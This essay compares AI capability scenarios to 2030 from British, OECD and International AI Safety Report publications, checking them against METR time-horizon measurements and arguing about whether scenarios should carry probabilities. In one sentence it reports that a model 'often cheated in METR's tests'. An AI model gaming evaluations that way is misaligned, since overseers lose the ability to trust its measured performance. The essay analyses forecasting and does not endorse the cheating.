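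The report still includes some judgements about likelihood. Its key findings say that the market for the most advanced AI "is expected to remain highly concentrated toward 2030". In the Open Frontier scenario, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, so this finding seems to imply that the scenario is unlikely.

### Which trend is continuing?

The British report defines its trajectories by whether progress slows, continues or accelerates relative to current trends, but it gives two very different rates for one of those trends. Its introduction cites METR's finding that the length of task AI can complete about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. Its evidence annex gives a doubling time of about seven months.

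The scenario descriptions fit the slower rate. In the continued-progress scenario, AI in 2030 rarely makes errors and completes software tasks that could take an experienced person a month or longer. The 80% time horizon is the better comparison for work that has to be reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of 70 minutes in February 2026, and doubling that every seven months gives a working month in spring 2030.

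The slow trajectory also fits. In both of its scenarios, progress slows after 2028. If the 80% time horizon doubled every seven months until then, it would reach about 35 hours, or four working days. In the report's summary of this trajectory, AI completes tasks that take people days.

At the 131-day doubling time METR has measured since 2023, AI would instead reach month-long tasks in August 2028, before the slowdown begins. A planner who accepts that rate would therefore have to treat the "slow" description as a sharp break from the trend within the next two years. The Government Office for Science says it didn't simply extrapolate any benchmark and that METR's data don't directly measure messier work, so this comparison is only a rough check.

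### The OECD's four growth rules

In February 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which describes four scenarios and attaches a growth rule to each. The scenarios include a plateau, unlike the British set, in which even the lowest capability score implies AI substantially more capable than today's.

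The table shows the 50% time horizon for software tasks in mid-2030. The last column recalculates it from the stated rules, starting from GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes and allowing 56 months of growth. The results reproduce the published figures.

| Scenario | Rule for each doubling | Published task length | Recalculated, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | 4.6 |
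| Progress Slows | Takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | 58 |
| Progress Continues | Always takes seven months | 24 days | 585 |
| Progress Accelerates | Takes 10% less time than the last | Over 1 month | About 90,000 |

The published units are easy to misread. Hobbs and colleagues count a month as 43,830 minutes, so their days appear to last 24 hours. If so, "2 days" is more than seven eight-hour working days, and "24 days" is about three and a half of METR's 167-hour working months. The accompanying text describes tasks that might take a person a month, which is much less ambitious than the calculation.

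The paper also stops the extrapolation at one month because task length may not be a useful measure beyond that. This doubt is reasonable, but the cut-off makes the two fastest scenarios look similar even though their growth rules give results more than 150 times apart. The starting value is fixed, so the spread comes entirely from those rules. In the fastest scenario, each doubling comes 10% faster than the last, a figure the paper calls relatively arbitrary. At 30%, that scenario would arrive in 2027, and at 3% it could take until 2034.

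The written descriptions draw on the calculation, research literature and interviews. Hobbs and colleagues score nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The best AI systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all of them. In the Progress Continues scenario, scores reach 3 or 4, and in Progress Accelerates they reach 5 except in physical manipulation and robotics, where they reach 4.

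Variants allow for uneven progress, which a single growth rate can't represent. In "Forgetful AI", for example, AI's creativity and its ability to reason about its own work keep improving but its memory does not, so it fails at tasks that require lasting learning on the job.

The paper assigns no probabilities to its four scenarios. It reports that the experts consulted for it expected performance in 2030 to be in line with Progress Slows or Progress Continues, although they all considered a wide range plausible. With four scenarios, readers have no single middle one to adopt as the forecast, but the experts' expectations point them to the middle two.

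### The same range in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, covers a similar range of scenarios. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. They say that shortages of data or energy could cause a slowdown, and that AI speeding up AI research could cause an acceleration.

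The range supports their argument about an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts before evidence is available may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for it may leave society exposed. If progress could either stall or accelerate within four years, neither choice is safe in every scenario.

The OECD paper relies on Epoch AI's 2024 feasibility analysis for its view that inputs can keep growing until about 2030. Hobbs and colleagues add that investors may not pay for this growth and that capability may not keep pace with compute.

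The three publications share much of their evidence and many of their people, so their agreement adds little support for the range. The Safety Report's foreword credits the OECD's research, and the OECD paper thanks the Safety Report's writers. Of the nine experts interviewed for the OECD paper, one chairs the Safety Report and six are among its senior advisers. The OECD paper's lead author also advised on the British scenarios.

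### What AI had already done by late 2026

AI passed the time horizon in the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario before the OECD published it. The scenario allows one doubling by mid-2030, from 137 minutes to 274. METR measured 289 minutes on the same set of tasks for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025, a month after the paper's cut-off for information. The measurement is uncertain enough that the true value could be below 274 minutes, but Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours on the newer set of tasks.

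Progress Slows is harder to judge. Its 2030 figure of 58 hours is within METR's wide interval for Opus 4.6. Starting from the central estimate of 12 hours, even METR's slowest doubling time would take AI past 58 hours in spring 2027, three years ahead of the scenario. However, METR's current tasks are too short to confirm that AI had reached that level.

Parts of the British slow trajectory also describe 2026 fairly well. In that trajectory, AI in 2030 speeds up AI research without fully automating it, which METR's November report found AI doing at Anthropic. AI can also already complete, with 50% success, software tasks that take a person twelve hours, or a day and a half of work.

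The case that AI had met the "continued" description is much weaker. That description requires AI to make errors only rarely as well as complete month-long tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated in METR's tests. There is no agreed test for other parts of the descriptions, such as being on par with "a competent human assistant". Even if AI passed a scenario's software figure early, progress could still slow afterwards, and AI might still lack the social and physical abilities in that scenario.

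### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The Government Office for Science defends its approach by distinguishing risk from deep uncertainty, in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown and more data will not resolve the question. Under deep uncertainty, a probability would look more precise than the knowledge behind it. Officials can still test a policy against all five futures, keep the parts that work in most of them and prepare changes for the rest.

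Surveys provide some support for this caution. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large 2023 survey, the median expert date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The previous year's median was thirteen years later, so an official who had built a plan around it would have had to redo the plan after a year. The 2023 median for full automation of labour, which also requires employers to deploy the machines, was 2116. Rewording the same question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

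People who use scenarios have to weight them somehow. When Britain's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the five scenarios, it took highly capable AI as given and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. In effect, this gave slow progress a weight of zero without anyone having to defend that number. The choice may be sensible for a stress test, since those three scenarios put the most pressure on the health service, but it left untested whether the department's plans would work if AI improved slowly.

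Similarly, many readers will probably take a middle scenario called "continued" as the forecast without noticing, because the name sounds like the default, particularly beside one called "Take-Off". If the authors published even rough probabilities, readers could at least check whether the authors also consider that scenario the most likely.

Probabilities also make scoring possible. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose research the Safety Report also draws on, asks an expert panel for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one expert gives the three scenarios 25%, 50% and 25%, and another gives them 5%, 90% and 5%. Both could endorse the same unweighted set, although their expectations differ greatly. A Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between each probability and the outcome, separates them:

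| Outcome | Score for 25/50/25 | Score for 5/90/5 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.375 | 0.015 |
| Rapid | 0.875 | 1.715 |

Lower scores are better, so the confident expert does much better if progress is moderate and much worse if it is rapid. Scoring requires a rule for deciding which description fits, which is difficult when AI is far ahead in software and behind in robotics. One result in 2030 would also be weak evidence of whether an expert is generally overconfident. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and questions that resolve every few months would address this sooner.

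They also object that even a well-calibrated probability, such as a 20% chance of some event, doesn't show a minister whether a policy would change it. They recommend conditional forecasts, which estimate the outcome under different choices, and observable triggers for revising a plan. One such trigger is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, which would call for a review of plans that assume slow progress.

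Many decisions need only a rough probability. Suppose a precaution costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage, but only in the Take-Off scenario. It is worth buying if Take-Off is more than 5% likely, so experts who put the chance at 10% and 40% would both recommend it. If their estimates were 2% and 10%, they would give opposite recommendations, and scenarios without probabilities would not help the minister choose between them.
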